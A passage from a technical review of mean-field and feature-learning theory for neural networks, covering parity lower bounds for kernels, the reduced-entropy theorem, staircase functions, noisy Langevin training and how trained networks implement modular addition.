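With five relevant bits among 50, M is 2,118,760. The average error is at least 0.95 with 100,000 examples, and reducing it to ½ takes more than a million. Yet 30 random examples contain enough information to identify the right parity, with only a 0.2 per cent chance that a wrong one also fits them. Someone who already knew the relevant bits could design a kernel for that parity, but a network with ordinary random weights treats all bits alike, so it does no better on one parity than on another.

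*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) shows that the problem extends beyond pure parities to other targets that depend on a few unknown bits. If the target's largest term is a product of D bits, any fixed kernel needs about dᴰ examples, even if the target also has simpler terms that could serve as clues.

These bounds concern squared error, which can be high even when every answer is right. For example, a network that outputs 0.01 times the correct parity has a squared error of 0.98, but its sign is always right. Nitanda and colleagues, in *How Structured Data Guides Feature Learning*, prove a separate lower bound on the share of wrong answers, which also applies to lazy networks.

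A learner can avoid the problem if it uses the answers to choose its features, even if it isn't a neural network. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) defines feature learning as a property that any statistical method could have, and shows that the LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, has this property under certain conditions.

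### Reduced entropy

Vaintrob and Hänni studied the mean-field limit. In their setting, the inputs are uniformly random strings of d bits, the target y takes values between −1 and 1, and the network has a fixed number of layers with N neurons in each hidden layer. The error is the mean squared error over all 2ᵈ inputs. Now draw all the weights from their Gaussian prior, without any training. The probability that this random network already computes y with an error of at most ε shrinks exponentially as the width grows. Vaintrob and Hänni measure how fast it shrinks per neuron:

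s(y, ε) = −(1/N) · log P(error ≤ ε), for N going to infinity

They call this the reduced entropy (strictly, the upper limit of the right-hand side). Functions with low reduced entropy have higher probability under the prior.

The network with one training example from an earlier section shows how this works, although it has no activation function, so the theorem below doesn't cover it. Its output is the average of N products aw, and the correct answer is 1. The probability that a random network has a squared error of at most 1/9 falls roughly like e^(−0.19N), so the reduced entropy is 0.19. For a squared error of at most 0.01, the reduced entropy is 0.32. With 100 neurons, the two probabilities are on the order of e⁻¹⁹ and e⁻³².

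Every Boolean function has a finite reduced entropy, because a network with about 2ᵈ neurons can memorise the whole table of answers. But the limit this places on the reduced entropy is exponential in d. Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem identifies the functions for which it is only polynomial. Take a series of target functions, one for each d, and keep the number of layers fixed. Then the following four statements are either all true or all false:

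1. The posterior of the infinitely wide network, given polynomially many random examples, has an expected error that goes to zero as d grows.
2. The same holds for the posterior of a network of some polynomial width.
3. Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with an error that goes to zero.
4. The reduced entropy of the target is polynomial in d.

Statement 3 is only about what a small network can compute, so the theorem turns a question about learning with infinitely wide networks into one about whether a small network exists. It also means that infinite width doesn't change the set of functions that the posterior can learn from polynomially many examples.

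The proof requires an activation function that is bounded, has no infinitely steep parts and isn't a polynomial. The clip function from the earlier XOR circuit qualifies, but ReLU, which is unbounded, doesn't. The posterior must also weight the data strongly enough, by a factor β that grows in proportion to N. Vaintrob and Hänni take the existence of the mean-field limit from earlier work.

### Widening and shrinking a network

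To prove the theorem, Vaintrob and Hänni need to convert between small and wide networks in both directions. They widen a network by cloning its neurons, as in the XOR circuit described earlier. A smaller example shows why cloning reduces a network's prior probability so little.

Suppose that one hidden layer has two neurons, which compute the OR and the AND of two bits. The next layer also has two neurons. One computes XOR, with weights 1 and −1 from OR and AND, and the other passes AND on, with weights 0 and 1. Now make two copies of every neuron and halve the weights between the layers:

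| To | From OR | From OR (copy) | From AND | From AND (copy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| XOR (copy) | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| AND | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| AND (copy) | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

If both bits are 1, all four neurons in the first layer output 1. Each XOR neuron then receives ½ + ½ − ½ − ½ = 0 and each AND neuron receives ½ + ½ = 1, exactly as in the small network. The sum of the squared weights was 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3 and is now 12 × ¼ = 3. With m copies of each neuron, every weight is divided by m but appears m² times, so this sum is the same at any width. The weights from the input and to the output keep their values. The output is an average over neurons, so copying every neuron the same number of times doesn't change it.

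Under the prior, the log-probability of these weights decreases in proportion to N times the sum of their squares. The reduced entropy measures this decrease per neuron, so it doesn't depend on the width if the sum of squares doesn't.

Because weights are continuous, exact copies have probability zero, so Vaintrob and Hänni use the near-copies described earlier. To imitate a network with 50 inputs and 20 neurons per layer, each neuron must satisfy about 71 conditions (50 input weights, 20 group totals and an output weight). If each condition must hold to within 0.01, each neuron adds about 71 × log 100 ≈ 330 to the reduced entropy at any width, plus an extra amount for large weights. The proof needs a much finer tolerance, but the total grows only logarithmically as the tolerance shrinks, so it remains polynomial. A function that a small network can compute therefore has low reduced entropy.

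Subsampling turns a wide network into a small one by keeping N₀ neurons chosen at random from the infinite population and scaling up their weights. In the example, keeping one neuron of each kind and doubling the weights gives back the original network. A random selection rarely represents each kind so evenly, but the resulting errors shrink like 1/√N₀.

A polynomial number of neurons can closely match an infinitely wide network's output on exponentially many inputs. Suppose that each neuron contributes between −1 and 1 to the output. Then, by a standard inequality, the average contribution of 8,000 random neurons is within 0.1 of the infinite network's output on all 2⁵⁰ inputs, with 99 per cent probability. This works because the chance of a larger error on any single input falls exponentially with the number of neurons, which offsets the number of inputs.

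Hidden layers are harder because the next layer could depend on very many weak patterns in the neurons' responses. Vaintrob and Hänni rank the patterns by strength, using the eigenvalues of the layer's kernel. Since the activation function is bounded by 1, the strengths add up to at most 1, so at most 100 patterns can have a strength of 0.01 or above. The construction keeps the strong patterns and replaces the weak ones with fresh random noise from the prior. They prove that this hardly changes the output on any input, as long as the reduced entropy is low.

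The resulting small network closely matches the infinite one on every input. This is stronger than Vaintrob's informal estimate in an earlier section, which allowed larger errors on a few inputs. But both networks may still compute the target incorrectly on a few inputs, because the theorem bounds only their average error. A later section discusses what a bound on average error still allows.

Subsampling also explains why few examples are enough. Every solution that is likely under the infinite network's posterior is close to some network of polynomial size. Networks of that size have only polynomially many weights, so one that fits a large enough polynomial number of random examples very probably has a small error on other inputs too.

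### How practical the theorem is

The polynomials in the theorem can be enormous because their exponents grow with the number of layers L, and Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that the constants are practical. If the required width were d²ᴸ, for instance, 50 bits would take about 6 million neurons with two layers and about 40 trillion with four. The theorem compares infinite width with some polynomial width, but doesn't cover every finite width in between. Vaintrob and Hänni leave those widths to a companion paper, because covering them also requires showing that averages over neurons don't fluctuate too much.

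Vaintrob and Hänni suggest, only as motivation, that a network can learn exactly those functions that small Boolean circuits compute. They don't go further because their conversions between widths don't preserve depth, which distinguishes many classes of circuits.

The theorem describes a posterior, and Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that training algorithms find it. This is the theorem's most important restriction for safety analysis. For at least one simple function, the difference between the posterior and what training finds is extreme.

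### Parity on half the bits

There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 bits from 100, so a fixed kernel cannot practically learn the parity of an unknown set of 50. But a small network can compute it. *Feature learning via mean-field Langevin dynamics* (Suzuki, Wu et al., 2023) gives a construction with one hidden layer, based on how many of the relevant bits are +1. This count has 51 possible values. For each value, a pair of steep tanh neurons responds only to that value, and the output adds up the pairs with alternating signs. About 102 neurons are enough, and the number grows linearly with the number of relevant bits.

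Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem therefore implies that the infinite-width posterior learns this parity from polynomially many examples. A computer can also find the right bits almost instantly by solving linear equations modulo 2. Each example gives one equation in 100 unknowns, so a few more than 100 random examples determine the answer.

Gradient descent gets its information about the answers in a different way. The part of the gradient that depends on them consists of averages of the form

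average of φ(x) · y(x)

where the function φ depends on the network's current weights. Suppose that small errors of up to τ distort each average. For any φ with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its averages with all the parities add up to at most 1, because the parities are orthogonal. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore produce an average larger than τ. For all the others, the learner may see just 0, and it learns nothing except that the target is not among those few.

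With τ = 0.001, one average can test at most a million parities. A trillion averages can test at most 10¹⁸ of the 10²⁹ parities, so the chance of finding a randomly chosen target is about one in 10¹¹. The number of averages needed grows exponentially with d.

Abbe and colleagues use this argument for targets that depend on a fixed number of bits, but the same count applies when half the bits are relevant. The argument proves that noisy gradient descent fails if each step uses the average over all inputs, but it doesn't prove this for ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses individual examples. No proof could cover every network trained that way, because researchers including Abbe have designed unusual networks in which stochastic gradient descent imitates any efficient learning algorithm, including one that solves linear equations. There is therefore good reason to expect ordinary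 networks to fail on half-parity, but this hasn't been proved. The parity of all the bits is an exception because there is only one such function, so the learner doesn't have to search for the relevant bits.

### Staircases

Gradient descent can do much better if the target provides clues. Abbe and colleagues compare two functions of four unknown bits, each written as +1 or −1:

x₁x₂x₃x₄

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

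The first function is a parity. They call the second a staircase, because each term adds one new bit to the term before it.

To learn the parity, a neuron has to increase its weights on the four relevant bits. At the start, the gradient for the weight on x₁ is roughly the product of the neuron's weights on the other three, each of which is about 1/√d. With d = 100, this product is about 0.001. A single random example produces noise of about 1, so it takes around a million examples to detect this signal. In the staircase, the term x₁ immediately gives the weight on x₁ a signal of about 1. Once that weight has grown, the term x₁x₂ gives the weight on x₂ a strong signal, and so on for the remaining bits.

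Abbe and colleagues measure this difference with a number called the leap. It is the largest number of new bits that any term of the target adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the four-bit parity has a leap of 4. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ also has a leap of 4, because its last term adds four new bits.

They conjecture that a standard network needs about d^(leap − 1) steps of stochastic gradient descent, with a new example at each step, and at least about d steps in any case. For targets of six bits among 100, this gives the following numbers of examples, if one ignores constants and logarithms:

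| Target | Leap | Fixed kernel | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | 10¹² | 10,000 |
| Full staircase of six terms | 1 | 10¹² | 100 |

Training that uses each example several times may need fewer. Abbe and colleagues suggest d^(leap/2), or about a million examples for the six-bit parity.

They proved a version of the conjecture only for Gaussian inputs and certain targets, using a two-layer network trained one layer at a time with bounded weights. For Boolean inputs, the conjecture excludes some special choices of coefficients because they had found staircases that gradient descent fails to learn in about d steps.

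The mean-field equation explains part of this pattern. In earlier work, the same group used it to show that gradient descent learns the four-bit staircase in about d steps and can't learn the four-bit parity in that time. But the equation follows real training for only about d steps and then becomes unreliable. It can therefore distinguish a leap of 1 from larger leaps, but not a leap of 2 from a leap of 4. For larger leaps, Abbe and colleagues had to analyse a finite network with separate training steps, without either continuum approximation. (A later section deals with how the loss changes over the course of such training.)

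### Noise, examples and computing time

Training can reach the mean-field solution if it includes noise and runs for long enough. Suzuki and colleagues studied mean-field Langevin dynamics, the noisy gradient descent from the first section. They proved that a two-layer network trained this way learns the parity of k of the d input bits with an error rate of roughly k²d/n after n examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For any fixed k, the number of examples grows linearly with d, whereas a fixed kernel needs about dᵏ. Even for k = d/2, the bound is only about d³ examples.

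The guarantee requires a lot of computing time, because both the number of neurons and the number of steps are exponential in d. The noise has to be weak, because a population of neurons that computes the parity differs from the prior by an amount proportional to d. At noise level λ, this difference carries a penalty of about λd, so λ can't be much larger than 1/d if the solution is to be worthwhile. But neurons also need noise to escape from poor positions, and the guaranteed escape time grows like e^(constant/λ) as the noise weakens. Suzuki and colleagues reduce the noise gradually during training, which lets them reach higher accuracy without making the exponential worse, but the computing time remains exponential in d.

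An upper bound like this may be far too high for easy cases. In an experiment with up to d = 150 input bits, a network with 2,000 neurons learned the XOR of two of them in 10,000 steps. Accuracy rose above chance once the number of examples was roughly proportional to d, and became nearly perfect when it was roughly proportional to d². But for half-parity, noisy gradient descent needs exponentially many averages, by the counting argument above, so a better analysis can't remove the exponential from the bound.

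Structure in the inputs can reduce both the number of examples and the amount of computation needed. Nitanda and colleagues let some input coordinates vary more than others, and found that learning parity takes fewer examples and neurons if the relevant bits are among the most variable. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu, 2024) replaces d with an effective dimension, which can be much smaller than d if the data have a simple structure. The number of examples needed grows almost linearly with this effective dimension, which also controls the amount of computation.

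These results show how the number of examples needed grows, but not the number itself. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) predicts the learning curve and compares the prediction with results from networks trained on parity by a noisy form of stochastic gradient descent. The simplest mean-field theory predicted that learning starts at some number of examples, but it put the transition in the wrong place, made it too gradual and overestimated the error afterwards. With one additional set of variables, the theory closely matched both the position and the sharpness of the transition. The extended theory also reproduced the effect of noise, a moderate amount of which reduces the number of examples needed. For this task at least, a mean-field calculation can predict whether a noisy network learns a discrete rule from a given amount of data.

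### Learning a rule for inputs of any size

So far, the number of bits has been the same in training and testing. For many discrete tasks, such as sorting, a network would ideally learn a procedure from short inputs and use it on longer ones. In *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, Davidovich and Ringel (2026) propose that a transformer "captures" such a task if, after training on inputs of up to some size T₀, it needs only on the order of log(T/T₀) further examples to reach the same accuracy at any larger size T. For example, if each doubling of the size requires 100 more examples, going from 16 tokens to 1,024 takes six doublings and 600 examples.

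They allow some extra examples because attention spreads over more tokens as the input gets longer, so even a correct procedure may need some readjustment. But if the number of extra examples could grow like a power of T, the network might just be relearning the task at each size.

Davidovich and Ringel then prove that an infinitely wide transformer can capture a task only if some algorithm solves most cases of it in little more than T³ operations. A computer can estimate a lazy transformer's prediction by comparing the new input with each training example through the kernel. Each comparison takes about T³ operations, and the number of examples can grow only logarithmically if the transformer captures the task. The whole calculation would therefore solve most cases of a captured task in little more than T³ operations.

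The limit falls to about T² if finite transformers approach the infinite one quickly enough as their width grows, because one could then run a finite network instead of computing the kernel. Davidovich and Ringel assume this fast convergence rather than proving it in general. Under that assumption, the T² limit applies to both the mean-field and lazy regimes. Feature learning can greatly reduce the number of examples needed, but it doesn't raise this limit on computation. Parity is well below the limit, since it takes only about T operations to compute, but it is hard to learn from examples.

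In their experiments, transformers captured sorting, induction (finding an earlier occurrence of a token and copying what followed it) and, only on average over several training runs, searching for a string of three tokens. As the T² limit predicts, they failed to capture parsing with a context-free grammar, a set of rules for nested structures such as matching brackets. But even with 40 layers, they also failed to capture two tasks within the limit, finding the shortest path between two points in a network and the maximum flow through one. Davidovich and Ringel suspect that infinitely wide transformers favour much simpler functions than their bounds require, which would explain these failures, but they have not proved it.

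## How much of the learned mechanism for modular addition can be predicted?

A guarantee that a network can learn a function from a given number of examples does not explain how the trained network computes it. Modular addition is the best task for studying this, because researchers have both reverse-engineered networks that learned it and solved equations for idealised versions of those networks. The equations predict the kind of mechanism well, but they are much worse at predicting the details that differ between trained networks, some of which depend on the random starting weights.

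### Addition as rotation

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted its training examples, but it began to answer the other pairs correctly only after thousands of further training steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

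Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. It puts the number a at the angle wa, where

w = 2πk/113

and k is a whole number from 1 to 56. This k is the frequency, the number of times the circle goes round as a runs through all 113 values. Adding the angles for a and b gives w(a + b). A full turn changes nothing, so the circle takes care of the "modulo 113" automatically. Each possible answer c then gets the score

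cos(w(a + b − c))

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. In the weights, the circle shows up as waves that rise and fall k times as the input number runs from 0 to 112. Any list of 113 numbers is a sum of such waves plus a constant, its Fourier decomposition. After grokking, only a few frequencies remained in the network's weights.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights on all five, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6. With all 56 frequencies, the right answer would score 56 and every other answer would score −½.

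### The same mechanism with squared neurons

The network has to multiply cosines to get from the two separate angles to their sum, and a neuron that squares its input can do this. Suppose that a neuron's weights for the first number form a wave with phase u (the amount by which the wave is shifted), its weights for the second number form a wave with phase v, and its output weights form a wave with phase u + v. All three have the same frequency. The neuron's contribution to the score of c is

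(cos(wa + u) + cos(wb + v))² · cos(wc + u + v)

The square contains the product 2·cos(wa + u)·cos(wb + v), which equals

cos(w(a + b) + u + v) + cos(w(a − b) + u − v)

Multiplying the first of these terms by cos(wc + u + v) gives ½cos(w(a + b − c)), in which the phases have cancelled, and a remainder that still contains them. All the other terms in the expansion also still contain u or v. If the network has many neurons whose phases are independent and spread uniformly around the circle, those terms average to zero. This leaves

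½ cos(w(a + b − c))

which peaks at the right answer.

In mean-field theory, the mechanism is a uniform density over the phases, which a finite network only approximates. With 100 neurons of random phase, the average at the right answer is 0.5, give or take 0.1, and with 10,000 neurons the error is about 0.01. A network with well-chosen phases needs far fewer neurons. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) proved in *Alternating Gradient Flows* that six neurons per frequency can be enough for the unwanted terms to cancel exactly.

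The cancellation depends on the architecture. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied networks that apply the same weights to both numbers, so that u = v. The squares of the single cosines then no longer average out, and the score becomes

½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c))

The network's output has two false peaks, at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true peak at a + b. For 3 + 9 modulo 23, the output is highest at 12, with smaller peaks at 6 and 18. He et al. proved that the correct answer still has the highest output when the network uses all frequencies equally.

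Their experiments also suggest that squaring is a reasonable substitute for ReLU. They trained 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23 and found one dominant frequency in each neuron, with an output phase twice the input phase, as the formula requires when u = v. When they replaced ReLU with x² or |x| without retraining, the network still got every answer right. With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, chance level for 23 answers. This is because ReLU(x) equals ½x + ½|x|. The first term cancels across neurons with evenly spread phases, and the second, like the square, has the same value for x and −x.

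### A phase transition in the posterior

These formulas show that waves can compute modular addition, but a theory should also derive them. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, do so for a Bayesian posterior by solving the mean-field loop between neurons and background. The network has two layers, squared activations and separate weights for the two numbers, and the training data are all p² pairs.

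The task looks the same after every number has moved a fixed distance around the circle. Because of this symmetry, the equations split into a separate problem for each frequency. Let x be the squared strength of one wave in a neuron's input weights. After a change of units, the negative logarithm of its probability has the form

p · (x − g x² + x³)

Neurons with low values are more probable. The first term comes from the prior, which favours small weights. The second favours neurons that reduce the network's error, and g rises as the training noise falls. The third is an extra penalty on large weights that Rubin and colleagues added to keep the problem solvable.

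This curve can have two valleys, one at x = 0, where the neuron has not learned the wave, and one near x = 1, where it has. At g = 1.9 the second valley is 0.09 higher than the first. With p = 401, the factor in front turns this difference into a probability ratio of about e³⁶. At g = 2 the valleys are equally deep, and at g = 2.1 the second is lower by 0.11. A slight change in g therefore moves almost all the probability from one valley to the other. Physicists call such a jump a first-order phase transition, and the standard example is boiling water.

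In a network, the jump is less abrupt because learning reduces the error that drives it. As more neurons learn the wave, the error shrinks and pulls g back towards 2. This produces a mixed phase, in which some neurons have learned the wave and others have not. For p = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the equations predict that this phase starts at a noise variance of about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over that range, the remaining error falls by about 30 per cent.

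The calculation also explains why a lazy network does badly. Before the transition, its kernel does not favor functions of a + b over functions of a + 2b or any other such combination, so the network needs on the order of p² examples, which is the whole table.

This work supports less than Vaintrob and Greenspan claim for it. They cite it as the main success of mean-field theory and describe it as a complete account of the modular addition network, verified to extremely high precision, that predicts the fraction of the data at which the transition happens. Rubin and colleagues trained an ensemble of 200 networks and found good agreement with their theory, but on a different task, a cubic function of continuous inputs. For modular addition, they solved the equations numerically and noted that the resulting waves agree with those in Andrey Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). Their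 theory of modular addition also does not include the fraction of the data as a variable, because the network sees every pair and only the noise varies.

This solution also differs from trained networks in the number of frequencies per neuron. The added penalty acts on each frequency separately, so the frequencies in a neuron are independent of each other, and one neuron can carry several. In the networks that He and colleagues trained, each neuron had just one. Rubin and colleagues report qualitatively similar results for a more natural penalty, but only from an approximate calculation.

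### How much data the transition needs

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, looked for a transition as the amount of training data varied. They trained transformers on ten fractions of the addition table for each of 13 primes, with 50 random starts per combination. As a sign of grokking, they measured how concentrated the variation in the network's responses was in its five strongest directions.

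A steep curve at one value of p is weak evidence of a real transition, since many smooth changes also look steep. Physicists therefore compare systems of different sizes, and Bi and colleagues used p as the size. If there is a real transition, plotting a certain measure of the spread between runs against the data fraction should give one curve for each p, with all the curves crossing at the same point. The largest fluctuations between runs should also keep growing with p, whereas they should level off if the change is smooth.

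The experiments favoured a transition. The curves crossed at a data fraction of about 0.39, and at about 0.42 in a finer sweep with primes up to 397. A model in which fluctuations grow fitted clearly better than one in which they level off, though Bi and colleagues tested only one model in which they level off. They could not tell whether the transition is first-order, as Rubin and colleagues' theory implies. One statistic suggested a first-order transition for the two largest primes. But such a transition should also divide the runs into those that had learned the structure and those that had not, and the runs did not divide this way.

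The threshold of 0.42 was measured, and none of these theories predicts it. The task alone can't determine it, because Nanda and colleagues' transformer generalised from 30 per cent of the table. The theory so far gives developers a reason to expect a threshold, but no way to calculate in advance how much data will produce a new mechanism.

### How a neuron settles on a frequency

Theorists knew about the waves before they derived them, so they may have built the answer into their equations. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this concern by starting from the training data. For a fixed first number a, the data pair each second number b with the answer b + a, which is a shift around the circle by a. Shifts give the same result in any order, and by a standard theorem, operations of this kind share a set of basic patterns. Each shift only multiplies each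 pattern by a number. For shifts around a circle, these patterns are the Fourier waves. As long as the weights are small, the shifts determine the main part of the gradient, so each wave in a neuron evolves independently of the others.

The recipe also works for a task where predicting Fourier waves would be wrong. For the bitwise XOR of two six-bit numbers, each shared pattern is a series of +1s and −1s giving the parity of some subset of the bits. Wang and colleagues trained networks on this task and found that the neurons that grew formed such patterns. They also traced the important part of the gradient to the curvature of the activation function at zero. This fits their finding that networks with tanh neurons, which have no curvature there, generalised poorly on modular addition, while those with squared neurons did well.

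This explains why the weights form waves, but at the start a neuron's random weights contain all frequencies. He and colleagues worked out how one of them wins. They used gradient flow on the full addition table, starting from very small weights. For each frequency, let α be the size of the wave in the input weights, β its size in the output weights, and D the amount by which the output phase differs from twice the input phase. Early in training, up to small errors,

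dα/dt = 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt = p α² cos D

dD/dt = −p (4β − α²/β) sin D

A wave grows only if its phases roughly match, and the last equation tends to bring them closer together. Once they match, each wave's size grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so a small lead widens quickly. If two waves start with matching phases and one is 10 per cent larger, the larger wave reaches infinite size under these equations when the smaller has grown only elevenfold. The equations fail before that point because they assume small weights, but by then one frequency dominates the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the winner depends on the waves' initial sizes and phases.

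Wang and colleagues tested a similar set of equations neuron by neuron. They ran the equations and the training from the same starting weights, for addition modulo 7 with 50 neurons. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93 per cent of these. There are only three frequencies modulo 7, so guessing would succeed about a third of the time. This is good evidence that frequencies compete within each neuron, but nobody has shown the same accuracy for p = 113, where 56 frequencies compete in each neuron.

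The frequency a neuron learns can therefore be partly predicted from its starting weights, but not from the task alone. The mean-field description averages over random starting weights, which removes the information needed for this prediction. This may not matter in a wide network, because every frequency is learned by some neurons. In He and colleagues' network for addition modulo 23, the 512 neurons covered all 11 frequencies.

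### When the data set the order

When the input favours some frequencies over others, a theory can also predict the order in which the network learns them. Kunin and colleagues approximate gradient flow from small starting weights by alternating two steps. In the first, most neurons are "dormant", with weights too small to affect the output. Each dormant neuron's weights independently turn towards the direction that would reduce the current error most, and slowly grow. The second step begins when a neuron's weights become large enough to affect the output. The active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling, and the dormant ones repeat the first step on the remaining error. The resulting loss curve has long flat stretches and sudden drops, a pattern researchers had already studied in networks without activation functions.

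For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represented each number by a shifted copy of one fixed pattern. In their test p was 20, and the pattern consisted of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory gives the loss after each drop as the sum of the squared strengths not yet learned, divided by p:

| Frequencies learned | Predicted loss | Minimum growth time for the next, relative to the first |
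|---|---|---|
| none | 6.56 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.31 | 64 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0 | – |

The last column compares neurons of equal starting size. It rises steeply because a dormant neuron's growth depends on the cube of the wave's strength. In practice the waits are shorter, since dormant neurons also grow a little while others are active. In the experiment, a network of 18 neurons learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and the plotted growth of each wave stayed close to the theory's curve. Kunin and colleagues do not quantify the error, and their proof that the two steps match gradient flow covers only a much simpler kind of network.

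The theory makes no such prediction for the usual version of the task. When each number is a separate symbol, as in Nanda and colleagues' experiment, the pattern is a single 1 followed by zeros. This pattern contains all frequencies at equal strength, so the theory gives no reason for the network to learn one before another, and the order depends on the random starting weights.

### Three stages of grokking

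Much of this theory assumes that the network trains on every pair of inputs, which leaves no unseen pairs to generalise to. To study grokking, He and colleagues trained on 75 per cent of the pairs modulo 23, with strong weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. They describe three stages.

1. The network memorises. All the waves in a neuron grow, though at different speeds. The network learns its training pairs and their mirror images, so that it knows 9 + 3 if it has seen 3 + 9, but it fails on pairs that are new in both orders.
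2. The winning wave in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay removes the others, and the error on new pairs drops sharply.
3. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates. It slowly cleans up what is left, and accuracy on new pairs creeps towards 100 per cent.

Wang and colleagues' experiments confirm that much depends on weight decay. They trained networks on 80 per cent of the addition table modulo 113, with a tenth of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without weight decay, a network fitted all the training labels, including the false ones, and got none of the new pairs right. With a moderate amount, it generalised, and with somewhat more, it also stopped fitting the false labels. With twice that amount, it failed to learn at all.

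He and colleagues inferred their three stages from measured curves. Their equations describe the early competition between waves but do not predict the step at which generalisation begins. An auditor examining the network at the end of the first stage would find the eventual winners already growing in the weights, but couldn't use the theory to predict how long they would take to change the network's answers.

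### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also combine the two angles in different ways, as *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) summarises that work. The "Clock", the algorithm from Nanda and colleagues' network, uses attention to help multiply the two inputs and gets the sum of the angles directly. The "Pizza" first averages the two points on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and doubling that angle gives 4.

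The Pizza has a characteristic weakness. The midpoint between 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. In general, the midpoint's distance from the centre is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)|

so the signal is weak for any pair on nearly opposite sides of the circle. A network can compensate by using several frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

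Zhong and colleagues found that architecture and training settings influence which algorithm a network learns, and that a single network can contain both. This makes it hard to deduce the mechanism from the task alone. Networks with different algorithms also perform worse on different inputs, even though the data and correct answers are the same.

McCracken and colleagues reply that both algorithms are versions of a more abstract one. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number's remainders modulo 7 and modulo 13 determine its remainder modulo 91. For instance, if the first two remainders are 3 and 10, the remainder modulo 91 must be 10. Similarly, a neuron with a suitable frequency can respond only to answers in one class, those that share a particular remainder, and neurons with several frequencies can together narrow the possibilities to one answer. When the modulus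 is prime, such as 113, no exact classes exist, but each neuron still responds to a set of numbers that lie close together on its own circle.

On this view, the number of frequencies should grow roughly like log p. McCracken and colleagues proved that, with m random frequencies, the right answer probably leads by a fixed share of m once m exceeds a multiple of log p. For p = 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer beats every other by 0.4 or more. For p of one million, twelve are enough. In experiments over a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies grew roughly like log p in transformers and in networks with trainable input embeddings. In networks with one to four layers, first-layer neurons also closely followed single waves.

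The Clock and the Pizza do share the abstract algorithm, but it covers both only because it leaves out the step where they differ. That omission is reasonable when explaining why networks find similar solutions, but it makes the algorithm less useful in an audit, which might need to look for the Pizza's weak spot. The theorem also shows only that a few frequencies are enough. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learns all of the frequencies, about p/2, while adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues discovered this change and say they don't know why it happens.

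### Would theory have found the mechanism "for free"?

Vaintrob and Greenspan claim that a mean-field analysis would have given Nanda and colleagues' interpretation "for free". This is plausible for the central idea, which a theorist could have worked out with pencil and paper. The symmetry of the addition table leads to Fourier waves, and Wang and colleagues explicitly derive them from the data. The matching of phases between input and output weights follows from the equations for training, and the sum over neurons then gives the right answer.

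However, the result would have described a different network. Rubin and colleagues' equations cover a single hidden layer of squared neurons with no attention, while Nanda and colleagues studied a transformer. Vaintrob and Greenspan concede in a footnote that the two analyses differ over Clock and Pizza, and add that either setting could be modified to produce either algorithm. But so far, researchers have learned which modification to make by looking inside trained networks. Theory also did not predict that a transformer would keep about five of the 56 frequencies, or which five.

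The theory does not predict which five of the 56 possible frequencies a given run will learn, and there are 3.8 million combinations. But an auditor who knows from the theory to expect waves can decompose the input weights and read off the frequencies in seconds, then check whether the phases match. Without that expectation, the weights look like tables of unremarkable numbers, and Nanda and colleagues' analysis took considerable detective work.

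### A layer of neurons as an integral

In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip and colleagues used a continuous model to check a trained ReLU layer. They point out that earlier analyses had left this layer unexplained. Nanda and colleagues described its inputs and outputs, and Zhong and colleagues tabulated its output for every input, which is exact but doesn't explain how the layer works and becomes impossible for large inputs.

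Yip and colleagues asked what the layer would compute with infinitely many neurons. In a Pizza network, the midpoint of the two numbers lies at the angle s = w(a + b)/2. A neuron with phase φ responds with ReLU(cos(s − φ)), up to a factor for the midpoint's distance from the centre, and passes this on with an output weight proportional to cos(wc − 2φ). Summing over all phases gives the integral

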